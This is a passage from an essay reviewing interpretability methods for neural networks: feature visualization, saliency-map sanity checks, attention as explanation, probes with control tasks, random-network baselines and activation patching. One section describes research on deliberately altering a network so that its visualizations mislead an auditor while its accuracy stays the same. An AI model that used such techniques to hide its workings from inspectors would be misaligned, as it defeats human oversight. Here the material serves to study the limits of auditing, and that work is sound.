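Only two of these are simply pictures of what excites the neuron. Olah and colleagues argue that a generated image establishes a causal link, because the program added everything in it to make the neuron fire more. They are mostly right about the link between that image and the neuron, but "everything" is slightly too strong, since the regularizer also affects what appears in the image. The link also doesn't show that ordinary photographs excite the neuron in the same way.

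*Curve Detectors* reports a more careful check of the photographs. Nick Cammarata, one of its authors, sorted more than 800 images by hand into curves, imperfect curves, curves facing the wrong way and unrelated images, without seeing how strongly neuron 3b:379 had responded to them. The groups corresponded well to different levels of activation. When the researchers weighted each level of activation by how often it occurred, curves and imperfect curves made up 55% of the neuron's total output.

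The remaining 45% is harder to interpret. Cammarata and colleagues attribute it to labeling mistakes and to noisy images that make the neuron misfire. To support this, they generated pictures of what had excited the neuron in particular photographs, and found faint curves that Cammarata had missed. They suggest that in these cases the neuron detects curves better than a person does. That may be true, and Cammarata reported seeing afterimages of curves after hours of sorting. But whenever the neuron and the human label disagreed, they relied on a picture built from the neuron's own inputs and concluded that the neuron was right, which makes the hypothesis hard to refute. Having several people independently look for the same faint curves would have been a better test.

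The measurements do more to rule out alternatives. Some drawn curves excited the neurons by up to 24 standard deviations more than the average photograph, even though the drawings contained no clocks or wheels. The neurons responded weakly to sharp angles and more strongly as the researchers rounded the corner into an arc. The drawings also showed, as the photographs had not, that barely visible changes in a curve could shift the activation by several standard deviations, so "detects curves" is only an approximate description. When the researchers rotated a photograph in the joint tuning test, the neuron for the next orientation started firing as the previous one stopped. A coincidental response to some other object would be unlikely to produce this pattern across the whole family of neurons.

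The last three arguments start from the network's weights. The weights from a smaller curve detector to a larger one in the same orientation form an arc of positive values, which rotates with the orientation. Readers still have to recognize the arc by eye, but nobody optimized an image to produce it. The argument from use depends more on the earlier methods, because someone must first have identified the later neurons as circle or spiral detectors, often from pictures.

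Tests with drawn images are much easier for curves than for complicated objects, because arcs are easy to draw. For a neuron that seems to detect dogs' heads, the researchers would need something like a three-dimensional model of a dog. Olah and colleagues write that the arguments from weights remain easy to apply there. They also consider generated images and photographs together to be quite a strong argument already. *Curve Detectors* adds that reading generated images is "a bit of a skill", and both claims can be tested.

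### Testing the pictures on people

A picture that explains what a neuron responds to should help people predict how the neuron will respond to new images. Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020) tested this on channels of InceptionV1 in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*. They showed each participant nine images that strongly excited a channel and nine that did the opposite. The images were either all photographs or all generated by the method of Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert. The participant then had to pick which of two new photographs strongly excited the channel.

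In the main experiment, ten participants were right 82% of the time with generated images and 92% with photographs. Guessing would give 50%, and participants who saw no reference images did little better than that. Participants were also more confident with photographs and, when they answered correctly, about 3.7 seconds faster. In a second experiment with 23 participants the gap was wider, at 72% against 91%. With only one reference image, as in many published figures, the scores fell to about 65% for generated images and 73% for photographs.

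Generated images do carry information about what a neuron responds to, but photographs, the simpler and earlier method, carry more, at least for this task. The experimenters had included the photographs only as a baseline, and the result surprised them.

A defender of generated images could object that the task favors photographs, because the new images were photographs too. Borowski and colleagues reasonably reply that people usually want to know how a network handles natural images. But the task may not test the main supposed advantage of generated images, which is that they separate a cause from the things that accompany it, such as a curve from a clock. If clocks and curves nearly always occur together in the test photographs, someone who wrongly believes that the channel detects clocks will still answer correctly. A fairer test of that advantage would use clocks without the right curve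 and curves without clocks. Until someone runs it, the 92% is good evidence that photographs help people predict responses to other photographs, but weak evidence that photographs identify what causes the response.

The new photographs were also extreme cases: one activated the channel as much as possible and the other as little as possible. Borowski and colleagues chose them to let participants perform at their best, so the scores are closer to an upper limit than to everyday performance. Most of a neuron's activations are not extreme. Neuron 3b:379, for example, fires at about 11% of image patches, usually weakly.

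The electroencephalographers' course taught people to read recordings. If reading generated images is also a skill, experience with neural networks did not provide it, since the second experiment found no significant difference between experts and lay participants. The test is rough, because some of the experts knew about image networks in general but not about these pictures in particular.

Neurons that Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert had picked as especially interpretable were slightly easier for participants than randomly chosen ones, but this difference was not significant either. That is mildly reassuring about the examples in published papers, though a study with ten participants could easily have missed a moderate difference.

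### Pictures that have nothing to do with the neuron's work

The participants were studying an ordinary network that nobody had tampered with. Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023), in *Don't trust your eyes*, asked what someone could do who wanted the pictures to mislead. Their trick depends on the fact that generated images, and the noisy stages on the way to them, look quite unlike photographs. They trained a small classifier to tell the two apart, which it did with 99.49% accuracy, and built it into InceptionV1. In simplified form, the altered neuron computes

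A = max(0, D − kE) + max(0, F − k(1 − E))

where F is the neuron's proper activation, D is a decoy, k is a very large number, and E is 1 for a photograph and 0 for an image from the optimization procedure. For a photograph, the first term is zero and A equals F, so the network behaves as usual. During optimization, the second term is zero and A equals D, so the program draws whatever excites the decoy. Geirhos and colleagues used this to make a neuron's picture show the Mona Lisa. They also gave every output neuron the picture belonging to a different category, and the network's accuracy fell only from 69.1% to 68.7%.

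A second method, which needs no classifier, adds components that stay inactive until a neuron's activation exceeds the highest level that photographs produce. Generated images usually excite a neuron far more than any photograph does, so they trigger these components. With the components added, all 512 channels in one layer of another network, ResNet-50, produced nearly identical pictures, and the network's accuracy did not change. These results matter most to an outside auditor, who might receive a network from a developer who wants to hide something. They don't show that ordinary training produces such circuits.

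Geirhos and colleagues therefore looked for something similar in an unaltered InceptionV1. They used the output neurons, whose meaning is known because each stands for a category. For each category, they compared the activations throughout the network for its generated image with those for real photographs. On their scale, 1 is the similarity between two photographs of the same category and 0 is the similarity between photographs of different categories. The score stayed near 0 through the first two-thirds of the layers and rose only in the last third. In many early and middle layers, the activations for a generated image of a crocodile were no more similar to those for a photograph of a crocodile than to those for a photograph of a pizza.

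They take this as a reason to doubt that generated images can explain how a network processes photographs, but it would be a mistake to conclude more than that.

A line drawing of a crocodile would probably also differ from photographs in the early layers, because it lacks their colors and textures, but it would still be a fair picture of a crocodile. The test also covered only output neurons. A curve detector has just a few layers beneath it, rather than the whole network, so there is less room for an image to activate it by a different route.

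Geirhos and colleagues also found channels that never fire for any image in the ImageNet training set. The pictures generated for these channels look as rich as those for working channels, so a picture alone can't establish that a channel does anything. These channels made up between 0.2% and 0.7% of the total in three versions of ResNet. InceptionV1 had none, so the problem doesn't affect the work on curves.

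Last, Geirhos and colleagues proved a limit on how well a neuron's two extreme images can predict its response to other images. Suppose a neuron's activation always lies between 0 and 1, and a researcher knows which image gives 1 and which gives 0. Guessing 0.5 for every other image will never be wrong by more than 0.5, and no method of interpreting the two extreme images can guarantee a smaller error. This is because for any network there is another with the same two extremes that behaves differently enough on other images to make the method fail. Without strong assumptions about the network, no method can even guarantee to tell whether a new image's activation is closer to the top or the bottom of the range.

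The proof concerns the worst case. Borowski's participants faced much the same question about a real network and were right 82% of the time, so trained networks evidently behave better than the worst case allows. The proof matters to anyone who needs a guarantee. Geirhos and colleagues say they don't consider generated images a dead end.

### Structure as evidence

Some researchers think that demanding numbers is a mistake at this stage. In *Reflections on Qualitative Research*, Olah and Jermyn (2024) argue that a young field doesn't yet know what to measure, so a precise measurement may track the wrong thing. In one example from their own team's work, summary statistics made a new training technique look promising, but when the researchers inspected the resulting features, they found that the statistics were misleading.

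They propose the "signal of structure" in place of statistical significance. They argue that an observation is trustworthy if it contains a pattern too complex to be noise and the pattern cannot have come from the measuring method or any other outside source. Their main historical example is Robert Hooke's drawings of cells under a microscope. They also cite the weights between curve detectors, and DeepDream, a technique that generates elaborate images by increasing the activation of a whole layer. They add that such findings hold even if they were cherry-picked, since the cells would be real even if Hooke had looked at hundreds of uninteresting specimens first.

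The argument works well against noise, but ruling out other sources of structure is much harder, and how far it can be done differs among the cases in this section. Le and colleagues limited only the overall size of the pixel values when they generated their face. Nothing in that limit favors faces, so the face must have come from the network. If the search uses a second network trained to generate realistic images, much of the structure may come from that second network. Similarly, much of the structure in Arthur Worthington's drawings of symmetrical splashes came from Worthington himself.

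The Mona Lisa is a harder case because it passes the test. The picture is far too complex to be noise, and its structure really is in the network because Geirhos and colleagues put it there, but it is useless as a guide to how the neuron responds to photographs. Szegedy's random directions involved no deception, but their themes also reflected something real about the layer without making those directions special. Rich structure is therefore good evidence that there is something to explain, but much weaker evidence for any particular explanation. Olah and Jermyn partly accept this when they say that people could argue over the interpretation of the curve weights. *Zoom In* contains an example from biology, in which Theodor Schwann correctly held in 1839 that living things consist of cells but mistakenly thought that cells form the way crystals do.

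Cherry-picked examples can support only claims that something exists. One clear curve circuit is enough to show that a network can contain one, but it doesn't show how many other neurons are equally clear.

The curve weights are probably the strongest evidence for Olah and Jermyn's view. Neither a photograph nor a regularizer contributed to the pattern, and it rotates with the neuron's orientation, which noise would not do. The researchers did multiply two sets of weights together and ignore a step between them, but this is unlikely to have created a rotating arc. Saliency maps are much weaker evidence, as Olah and Jermyn acknowledge. Some look highly structured mainly because the underlying photograph is, so a researcher needs a separate experiment to find out whether the network contributed anything.

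## Heat maps, probes and the arrival of control experiments

For several years after 2013, researchers judged saliency maps mostly by whether the highlighted parts of the picture looked sensible. Around 2018 they started to run *negative controls*, tests on a case where the effect should be absent, such as a network with random weights.

### How a saliency map works

The simplest method uses the gradient. An image classifier computes a score S for every category, and the researcher picks one category, say "junco", a small bird. For each pixel, a program then calculates how fast the score would rise or fall if that pixel became slightly brighter:

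E(x) = ∂S/∂x

Suppose a network takes two pixels as input and computes S = 3x₁ − 0.5x₂. Its map is (3, −0.5) for every picture, so changing the first pixel changes S six times as much as changing the second by the same amount. In a real network the map also depends on the picture, because the picture determines which neurons have an activation of zero and pass nothing on. Researchers often drop the minus signs and show the size of each number as brightness.

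The gradient describes how a tiny change in a pixel affects the score, which can differ a lot from the pixel's contribution to the answer. If the score has already leveled off, even an important pixel may have a gradient close to zero. Gradient maps also look noisy, so researchers developed many variations. One of them, SmoothGrad, makes several copies of the picture, adds different random noise to each, and averages the resulting maps.

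A program that simply traces outlines would pick out the bird. A saliency map that does the same seems convincing because the viewer already knows where the bird is and expects the network to use that part of the image. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) tested this with an edge detector, a standard tool that marks sharp changes in brightness and has no access to the network. Its output looked strikingly similar to several kinds of saliency map.

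### Randomizing the network

Adebayo and colleagues started with Inception v3, a classifier trained on ImageNet, and computed heat maps for a set of pictures. They replaced the weights nearest the output with random numbers and computed the maps again. They repeated this one block of layers at a time, moving toward the input, until after 17 stages nothing the network had learned was left. At each stage they compared the new map with the original, partly by ranking the pixels in each by importance and correlating the rankings. They also randomized one layer at a time, and repeated the tests on smaller networks trained on handwritten digits and pictures of clothing.

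| Method | How it differs from the plain gradient | Effect of randomizing the weights |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | | Map changed |
| GradCAM | Combines the last convolutional layer's activation grids, weighted by their gradients | Map changed |
| Gradient × input | Multiplies each pixel's gradient by the pixel's value | Looked similar, but the signs changed |
| Integrated gradients | Adds up gradients between a blank image and the picture, then multiplies by the difference between the two | Looked similar, but the signs changed |
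| Guided backpropagation | Discards negative gradients at each neuron on the way back | Almost no change |
| Guided GradCAM | Multiplies GradCAM by guided backpropagation | Almost no change |

Guided backpropagation and Guided GradCAM clearly failed, because a map that stays the same when the network loses everything it has learned can't help anyone find a fault in what it has learned. Results for integrated gradients and gradient × input were mixed. The correlation between the signed rankings fell to zero almost immediately, but the outline of the bird remained visible after several blocks had been randomized, so someone looking at the maps would probably have missed the change.

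In a second test, Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the labels of the training images, so a picture of a 3 might be labeled 7, and trained a new network on them. The network memorized more than 95% of the labels but did no better than chance on new images. The gradient, SmoothGrad and GradCAM maps changed substantially. Guided backpropagation still highlighted most of the digit, and Adebayo and colleagues thought an analyst could mistake this network's integrated-gradients maps for legitimate ones.

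They traced part of the problem to the design of the networks. In a network with a single layer that applies one small filter everywhere, the gradient at a pixel depends on which neurons around it are active. The pattern of active neurons is the same throughout an even patch of sky, so the map is flat there, but it changes at the edge of a wing. Edges therefore show up even if the filter is random. Some methods also multiply the gradient by the input. For digits on a black background, the background pixels are zero, so the product is zero there whatever the gradient is, and the digit appears in every map.

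This is the kind of failure to expect from mechanical objectivity. The outlines are comparable to Otto Funke's yellow tint, except that Funke knew about the tint, while the researchers did not know that the outlines were independent of the weights. Adebayo and colleagues observe that visual appeal had often guided the development of the methods. Taste therefore still influenced which formula people used, even though using a fixed formula kept it out of each individual map.

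The test can mislead on a photograph of one bird against a plain background. An accurate map for a trained network and a meaningless map for a random one may both highlight the bird, because there is little else to highlight. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) describes tasks with two objects in each image, only one of which determines the label. On these tasks, guided backpropagation highlighted the right object, and its maps for trained and random networks differed. Its original failure therefore depended on the images used, and the method may be useful on others. The failure is still a good reason to check the method before trusting it on ordinary photographs.

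### Removing pixels and retraining

If a heat map correctly marks the pixels that matter to a classifier, deleting those pixels should make the classifier less accurate. Researchers had used this test for some time, but a photograph with many pixels grayed out looks unlike the training images, and that alone can cause mistakes. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, found that graying out 90% of pixels at random cut a classifier's accuracy on ImageNet from 76.68% to 0.5%.

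They called their solution ROAR, for "remove and retrain". For each method, they ranked the pixels of every training and test image, replaced a fixed share of the top-ranked ones with the average color, and trained five new networks from scratch on the altered images. Networks retrained on images with a random 90% of the pixels replaced still reached 63.53% accuracy, so most of the earlier drop came from the altered images being unfamiliar to the original network rather than from lost information.

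Hooker and colleagues showed why retraining matters using artificial data with 16 inputs, only four of which were informative. They ranked the inputs in the worst possible order, with the useless ones at the top, and removed them in that order. Without retraining, accuracy fell quickly, which made the ranking look good. When they retrained the model after each removal, accuracy did not fall until the 12 useless inputs were gone and they began removing the informative ones.

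They included two controls that ignore the network, a random ranking and an edge filter. On all three photograph collections, removing the pixels chosen by gradients, integrated gradients or guided backpropagation did *less* damage than removing random pixels. SmoothGrad did no better. Two variants of SmoothGrad, one that squares the noisy maps before averaging and one that takes their variance, easily beat both controls.

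Gradient maps had passed the randomization tests but did worse than a random ranking under ROAR. These results are compatible because the randomization tests check whether a map depends on what the network learned, while ROAR checks whether the chosen pixels contain information that a new network can't find elsewhere. Suppose a classifier recognizes juncos entirely by their heads, and a perfect map marks the head. If the heads are removed, a new network may learn to use the wings and lose little accuracy. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that inputs can be redundant and suggest looking for a sudden drop in accuracy as more pixels are removed. But photographs remain recognizable with a tenth of their pixels, so a poor ROAR score is weak evidence that a map misdescribes the original network.

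A good score can also be misleading. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) reports that the test has a persistent bias related to a map's blurriness. This bias may have raised the scores of the two winning methods, which tended to remove whole objects while the others removed scattered pixels.

### The dispute over attention

Language researchers had an even more tempting kind of heat map, because it seemed to come from the network itself. Many text classifiers of the late 2010s turned each word into a list of numbers hₜ that also reflected the words around it. They then gave each word an *attention weight* αₜ, with the weights adding up to 1, and based the answer on the weighted average Σ αₜhₜ. Researchers often highlighted the words with large weights and presented them as the reasons for the answer.

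Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, argued that the weights usually don't support this reading. They first compared attention with two other measures of a word's importance, the gradient and the change in output after deleting the word. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none, the agreement between attention and gradients was about 0.37 for movie reviews and about 0.1 for newsgroup posts on baseball and hockey. In a simpler network that didn't mix information between words, it was about 0.65 for both datasets.

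Jain and Wallace also changed the attention weights while keeping everything else fixed. In one negative review, the network gave a large weight to "waste", but a very different set of weights that emphasized "was" produced practically the same output. Shuffling this review's weights at random typically changed the output by only 0.006. They found such alternatives for many texts in nearly every dataset. The main exception was hospital records of patients with diabetes, perhaps because a few words in those records are enough to determine the answer.

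Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accepted the evidence on correlations but objected to the altered weights. Jain and Wallace had chosen new weights separately for each text, and no trained network had produced them. A 179-word review has 179 weights to adjust and only one output to preserve, so it is unsurprising that alternatives can be found. Wiegreffe and Pinter added that finding another explanation doesn't make the original one false.

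Wiegreffe and Pinter proposed several controls. They trained networks with the attention weights fixed to be equal, and on news articles these performed almost as well as the originals (0.960 against 0.964 on a standard accuracy measure). Attention added almost nothing to performance on that task, so altering it could reveal little about whether attention explains a network's predictions. They also trained the same network eight times from different random starting points. For patients without diabetes, the weights varied a great deal between runs, which made Jain and Wallace's alternative weights look less remarkable.

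Wiegreffe and Pinter then trained whole networks to give the same answers as the originals while using attention weights that were as different as possible. They succeeded, although the weights were less extreme than those Jain and Wallace had found. To test whether the alternative weights were as good as the originals, they used each set to guide a simple network that looked at one word at a time. On movie reviews, it scored 0.905 with the original weights, 0.863 with equal weights and 0.700 with the alternatives. One of the four datasets, on types of anemia, showed no such gap.

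The guide experiment is good evidence that attention weights pick out words that are useful for the task. It's weaker evidence about why the original network gave its answer, because a different network did the classifying. Wiegreffe and Pinter partly concede this by saying that the alternatives they found should worry anyone who wants the one true account of a network's decision. They defend attention mainly as a *plausible* explanation, while Jain and Wallace asked whether it was *faithful*, so the two papers disagree less than their titles suggest. Both studied older recurrent networks, and neither set of results applies directly to transformers, which have many attention heads in every layer.

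The people who ran these tests were insiders. Been Kim, who had helped develop SmoothGrad, co-wrote both the randomization study and the ROAR study. *Attention is not Explanation* had a co-author who had earlier presented a form of attention as a source of interpretability. Theodore Porter's account, in which experts adopt strict rules because outsiders distrust them, therefore doesn't explain this episode well. John Pickstone's emphasis on methods that work fits better, since the controls caught mistakes that the researchers had been making.

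### Scoring single neurons

Measurement was another way to rely less on the viewer's eye. Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, scored neurons against a collection of images in which people had labeled objects, parts, textures and colors, mostly pixel by pixel. For each neuron, they found the activation level that it exceeds only 0.5% of the time and marked the regions above that level. They then compared the marked regions with the labels for each concept:

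IoU = (pixels both marked and labeled) / (pixels either marked or labeled)

Suppose a neuron's marked regions cover 1,000 pixels across the whole collection, cats cover 4,000, and 300 pixels belong to both. The score is 300 / (1,000 + 4,000 − 300), or about 0.064. Bau and colleagues counted any neuron above 0.04 as a detector, so this one would count as a cat detector even though 70% of its marked pixels lie outside cats. They report that the networks ranked in the same order at other thresholds, so the score seems reasonable for comparing networks, but it doesn't justify calling this neuron a "cat detector".

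Human raters accepted 71% of the automatic labels as descriptive in the last convolutional layer of one network, compared with 91% of labels written by people. In the first layer, they accepted 37% of the automatic labels and 82% of the human-written ones. The method can only choose from the concepts in its collection, and in one case it labeled a neuron "crosswalk" where a person had written "horizontal lines".

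In the study's best control, Bau and colleagues rotated a layer's axes into random mixtures of neurons, which cut the number of distinct concepts that had a detector by 80%. They could undo the rotation in the next layer, so the rotated network gave exactly the same answers as the original. The network's accuracy therefore did not depend on individual neurons matching concepts.

Clear tuning does not show that a neuron matters to the network. Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, measured each neuron's *class selectivity*, meaning how much its response differs between categories, and then removed neurons to see how much accuracy fell. Selective neurons were no more important than unselective ones. In networks trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, selectivity and importance were negatively correlated (−0.428),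 mostly because of the early layers.

This result was uncomfortable for anyone who had chosen neurons to study because they looked clear, but it is easy to overstate, because a neuron can have a fairly clear meaning and still have low class selectivity. A curve detector, for example, fires for clocks, wheels and bowls. Early layers contain many such neurons, which could account for part of the negative correlation.

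Removing neurons one at a time can also mislead when several of them do the same job. *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020) describes a follow-up in which researchers removed many neurons together and found that selectivity was mildly beneficial. *Selectivity considered harmful* (2020) adds that removal can't reveal whether a network needed to *learn* selective neurons. *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training* (2023) presents evidence that these neurons matter most early in training.

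Scores and pictures both depend on the dataset. In 2021 Bolukbasi and colleagues described an "interpretability illusion" in BERT, a language model from 2018. The sentences that activated a neuron most strongly suggested one meaning in one collection of text and a different meaning in another, so a researcher who looked at only one collection could not have noticed the problem. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux and colleagues, 2025) cites this as a case of neurons that only appear to encode a concept.

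### Probes and control tasks

When a probe predicts a word's part of speech from a language model's activations, the activations may encode grammar, or the probe may have identified the word and memorized, for example, that "dog" is usually a noun. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) introduced a way to measure how much a probe can memorize.

They kept the 45 possible parts of speech but assigned one at random to each distinct word. "Dog" might become a preposition and "ran" an adjective, in every sentence where they occur. Nothing in English grammar helps with this *control task*, so the probe has to identify each word and remember its label. They defined a probe's *selectivity*, which is unrelated to the class selectivity of a neuron, as

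selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

The results for the first layer of ELMo, another language model from 2018, were as follows.

| Probe | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 neurons | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 neurons | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The three probes are about equally accurate on the real task. The probe with 1,000 hidden neurons, a common size at the time, could learn meaningless labels nearly as well as real ones, so its 97.3% accuracy is weak evidence that ELMo encodes grammar. Dropout, the usual way of restraining a probe, did not reliably help. The control also changed a comparison between layers. A linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but more selective on the second (31.4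 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that the probe may be more accurate on the first layer simply because words are easier to identify there.

That explanation also implies a problem with the measure, because the control score depends partly on the language model. A probe can do well on the control task only if it can identify words from the model's activations. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports a probing method that scored 74.48% on a control task, only 19.80 points below its score on the real task, even though it was the most selective method in the paper's other tests. The paper therefore questions the assumption that success on random labels is due to the probe alone.

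Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, preferred to measure how compactly the labels can be encoded for someone who already has the activations. The code is shorter when the activations make a property easy to read than when the probe has to memorize the labels. They found that this measure, unlike selectivity, did not require careful tuning of the probe.

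Researchers still use control tasks, adapted to each experiment. A control only tests for the shortcut its designer thought of, so Barez and colleagues slightly overstate the case when they write that high selectivity indicates that a model genuinely encodes the property. For example, the probes in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) predict which internal states from a model's written reasoning will produce the right answer when researchers copy them into a run without the reasoning. Early states succeed more often than late ones, so a probe could do well just by detecting a state's position, and shuffling the labels without regard to position would not reveal this.

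The researchers therefore also shuffled labels only among states at the same position. All 50 of their main probes still beat the control. The average margin was 0.284 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 for Qwen 2.5 7B, on a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect probe scores 1. *Refit the Probe* (2026) used artificial tasks and found an almost complete separation between real and control probes. Control probes were about 50% accurate at telling whether a count was odd or even, and real probes were at least 99.97% accurate.

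### The dead salmon

In 2009 Craig Bennett and colleagues put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and asked it to judge their emotions. A standard analysis found places in the salmon's brain whose activity predicted the emotional content. The cause was a statistical error. If an analyst checks 10,000 places and accepts any result that chance would produce 5% of the time, about 500 will pass even if there is no real effect, so researchers have to apply a stricter threshold when they make many comparisons.

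Méloux and colleagues argue that interpretability methods can produce false positives like the apparent brain activity in the fMRI study of a dead salmon. They gave 300 sentences from movie reviews to a copy of BERT with random weights, and found many apparently significant correlations between its activations and whether the review was positive. Correcting for multiple comparisons would remove these correlations, as it does for the salmon. Effects that are well above chance but no larger than those in a random network are a harder problem. Adebayo's maps are an example, and researchers have reported similar problems with sparse autoencoders trained on random networks.

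Their remedy is to treat the random network as the null hypothesis. The researcher computes some measure of success T on the real network, such as the accuracy of a probe, then resets the weights at random and repeats the whole analysis B times. The p-value is

p = (1 + number of random networks with T at least as high) / (B + 1)

With 100 random networks, p is about 0.04 (4/101) if three match the real one, and about 0.01 if none do. Twenty networks are enough to get p below the customary 0.05 if none match.

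Méloux and colleagues tried this on three probing tasks. On movie reviews, probes on every layer of the trained BERT did much better than guessing, but no layer was statistically distinguishable from the random versions. On parts of speech, only the middle layers were distinguishable. The third task was to estimate the latitude and longitude of places from Pythia-160m, a small language model. A probe explained about 45% of the variation using only the model's initial representation of each word, before further layers processed it. The later layers added a modest but statistically clear improvement over random ones.

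The salmon is an imperfect parallel because a dead fish contains no information about the photographs in front of it, whereas a random network still passes its input along in scrambled form. "Excellent" and "awful" produce different activations in a random BERT, and a probe can learn which is which. A probe that succeeds there has found real information, but it would be a mistake to credit the network's training for it. Méloux and colleagues make the same point about parts of speech, warning against concluding that the other layers lack the information. The movie-review result doesn't show that training added nothing either, since the trained network's advantage grew steadily in the later layers.

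### What a passed control rules out

*Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) applies the randomization test to a new kind of saliency map. The maps changed a lot when the researchers randomized the weights, and the paper takes this to suggest that the highlighted regions are "indeed what the model sees". The test can't support that conclusion, because a program that added up the network's weights and used the total to generate a random pattern would also pass. Its maps would change completely whenever the weights changed, but they would reveal nothing about what the network sees. Adebayo and colleagues presented their tests as a way to reject methods for particular tasks, and the tests are much better suited to that than to validating methods.

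Passing a control rules out only explanations that would apply equally well to the control case. A better result on a trained network than on a fully random one shows that training made a difference, but not which part of the network is responsible. To find that part, Méloux and colleagues suggest resetting one block of layers at a time. They also suggest comparisons with a partly trained network and with randomly rotated activations. They ask researchers to report which comparison they used, because each addresses a different question.

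Comparisons of this kind also do not show that a network uses the information a probe finds. Hu and colleagues cite experiments on language models in which a probe's accuracy did not reliably indicate how much the information mattered to the model's behavior.

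## Interventions on the network

Mueller and colleagues suggest that researchers began changing activations, instead of only reading them, because they were dissatisfied with probing studies, which lacked consistent baselines and rarely tested their claims causally. In 2018 Giulianelli and colleagues combined the two approaches by training a probe and then using its gradients to alter the network's activations. Around the same time, other researchers forced single neurons on or off in image-generating networks, and later in translation systems.

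### What to put in place of an activation

Ablation is meant to remove a component's contribution, but an activation always has some value, so researchers have to choose a replacement. *Zero ablation* sets the activation to 0, *mean ablation* sets it to its average over many inputs, and *resample ablation* sets it to its value on another, randomly chosen input.

Suppose a component outputs 12 when a sentence repeats a name and 8 when it doesn't, and both kinds of sentence are equally common. A later component subtracts 10 from this output and reacts to the result, which is normally 2 or −2. Zero ablation changes the result to −10, which never normally occurs. Mean ablation changes it to 0, which is also new but less extreme. Resample ablation gives 2 or −2, but the value no longer depends on the current sentence. If zero ablation ruins the network's output, the cause may be the unusual value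 rather than the missing information.

Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* (2022) defends resampling by arguing that researchers who say a component doesn't matter to a task usually mean that it carries no relevant information, not that the network would run equally well without it. Resampling keeps the component's usual range of activations and breaks only their connection with the current input. But it adds random variation, so researchers have to average over many draws.

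### Patching, with numbers

An ablation can damage everything a component does. Activation patching is more selective because the researcher takes the substitute value from a run on a carefully chosen second prompt. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) gives the example of "The Colosseum is in", which a language model completes with "Rome", and "The Louvre is in", which it completes with "Paris". The researcher runs the model on both prompts and saves the activations, then reruns it on one prompt while overwriting a chosen activation with the one saved from the other.

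Researchers often measure the result in *logits*, the raw scores that a model gives to possible next tokens before converting them to probabilities. Suppose that the logit for "Rome" minus the logit for "Paris" is 3 on the Colosseum prompt (the clean run) and −1 on the Louvre prompt (the corrupted run). The researcher copies one attention head's output from the clean run into the corrupted run, and the difference rises to 2. Then

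share restored = (patched − corrupted) / (clean − corrupted) = (2 − (−1)) / (3 − (−1)) = 75%

"Rome" was about 20 times as likely as "Paris" in the clean run, about a third as likely in the corrupted run, and about seven times as likely after patching. The percentages restored by different heads need not add up to 100%, since a second head further along the same route might also restore 75% by itself.

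Heimersheim and Nanda prefer the logit difference to the probability of the right answer because adding 2 to a logit can raise a probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on the starting probability. The logit difference can also mislead, because a corrupted run usually favors the wrong answer strongly. A patch that only damages the model can therefore lower the wrong answer's logit and look like a partial recovery, so they recommend checking the two logits separately.

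The experiment can find only components that behave differently on the two prompts, so the choice of second prompt determines what it can find. Replacing the Colosseum with the Louvre locates components that deal with the landmark, while translating the Colosseum prompt into Italian locates those that deal with language. Neither change locates a component that registers that the answer should be a place, because that component behaves the same way on both prompts.

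The direction of copying matters too. Copying clean activations into a corrupted run, or *denoising*, tests whether a component is sufficient to restore the behavior. Copying corrupted activations into a clean run, or *noising*, tests whether the component is necessary to maintain it. Heimersheim and Nanda illustrate the difference with a component C that depends on two others, A and B:

| How C works | Denoising has an effect at | Noising has an effect at |
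|---|---|---|
| C needs both A and B | C only | A, B and C |
| C needs either A or B | A, B and C | C only |

If C needs both inputs, restoring A alone does nothing because B is still corrupted. If either input is enough, corrupting A alone does nothing because B is still intact. *PatchLens* (2026), which adapts patching for people without technical training, oversimplifies when it explains that an unchanged output means the relevant information was encoded elsewhere. In the first row of the table, A carries relevant information, but denoising it changes nothing.

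### The indirect-object circuit

In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) used interventions to explain how GPT-2 small, a language model with 12 layers of 12 attention heads each, completes one kind of sentence. An example is "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", where the natural next word is "Mary". Mary is the indirect object and John is the subject.

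Across 100,000 such sentences, built from 15 templates with random names, places and objects, the logit for the indirect object (the correct name) exceeded the logit for the subject by 3.56 on average, and it was higher in 99.3% of cases. The model gave the correct name an average probability of only 49%, because many other words could follow. The circuit therefore mainly explains how the model chooses between the two names, not how it decides to produce a name.

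Wang and colleagues found that a set of attention heads does the task in roughly the way a person could, by listing the names in the sentence, crossing out any that occur twice and giving the one that remains. They worked backwards from the output, using a version of patching they called *path patching*. Unlike ordinary patching, which changes everything downstream of a head, path patching changes only what the head sends directly to a chosen target. It can therefore separate a head that affects the output itself from one that works through other heads. The substitute activations came from sentences with the same grammar but three unrelated names, none of them repeated.

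Wang and colleagues first looked for heads that affect the output. Patching three heads in the later layers sharply lowered the logit difference. These heads mostly attended to the indirect object, and Wang and colleagues guessed that they copy whatever name they attend to. To test this, they calculated what each head would write if it attended fully to a given name. The name was among the five highest-scoring tokens more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head. They then looked for the heads that affect where these *name mover heads* attend, and kept working back toward the input in the same way.

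| Class of head | What it does |
|---|---|
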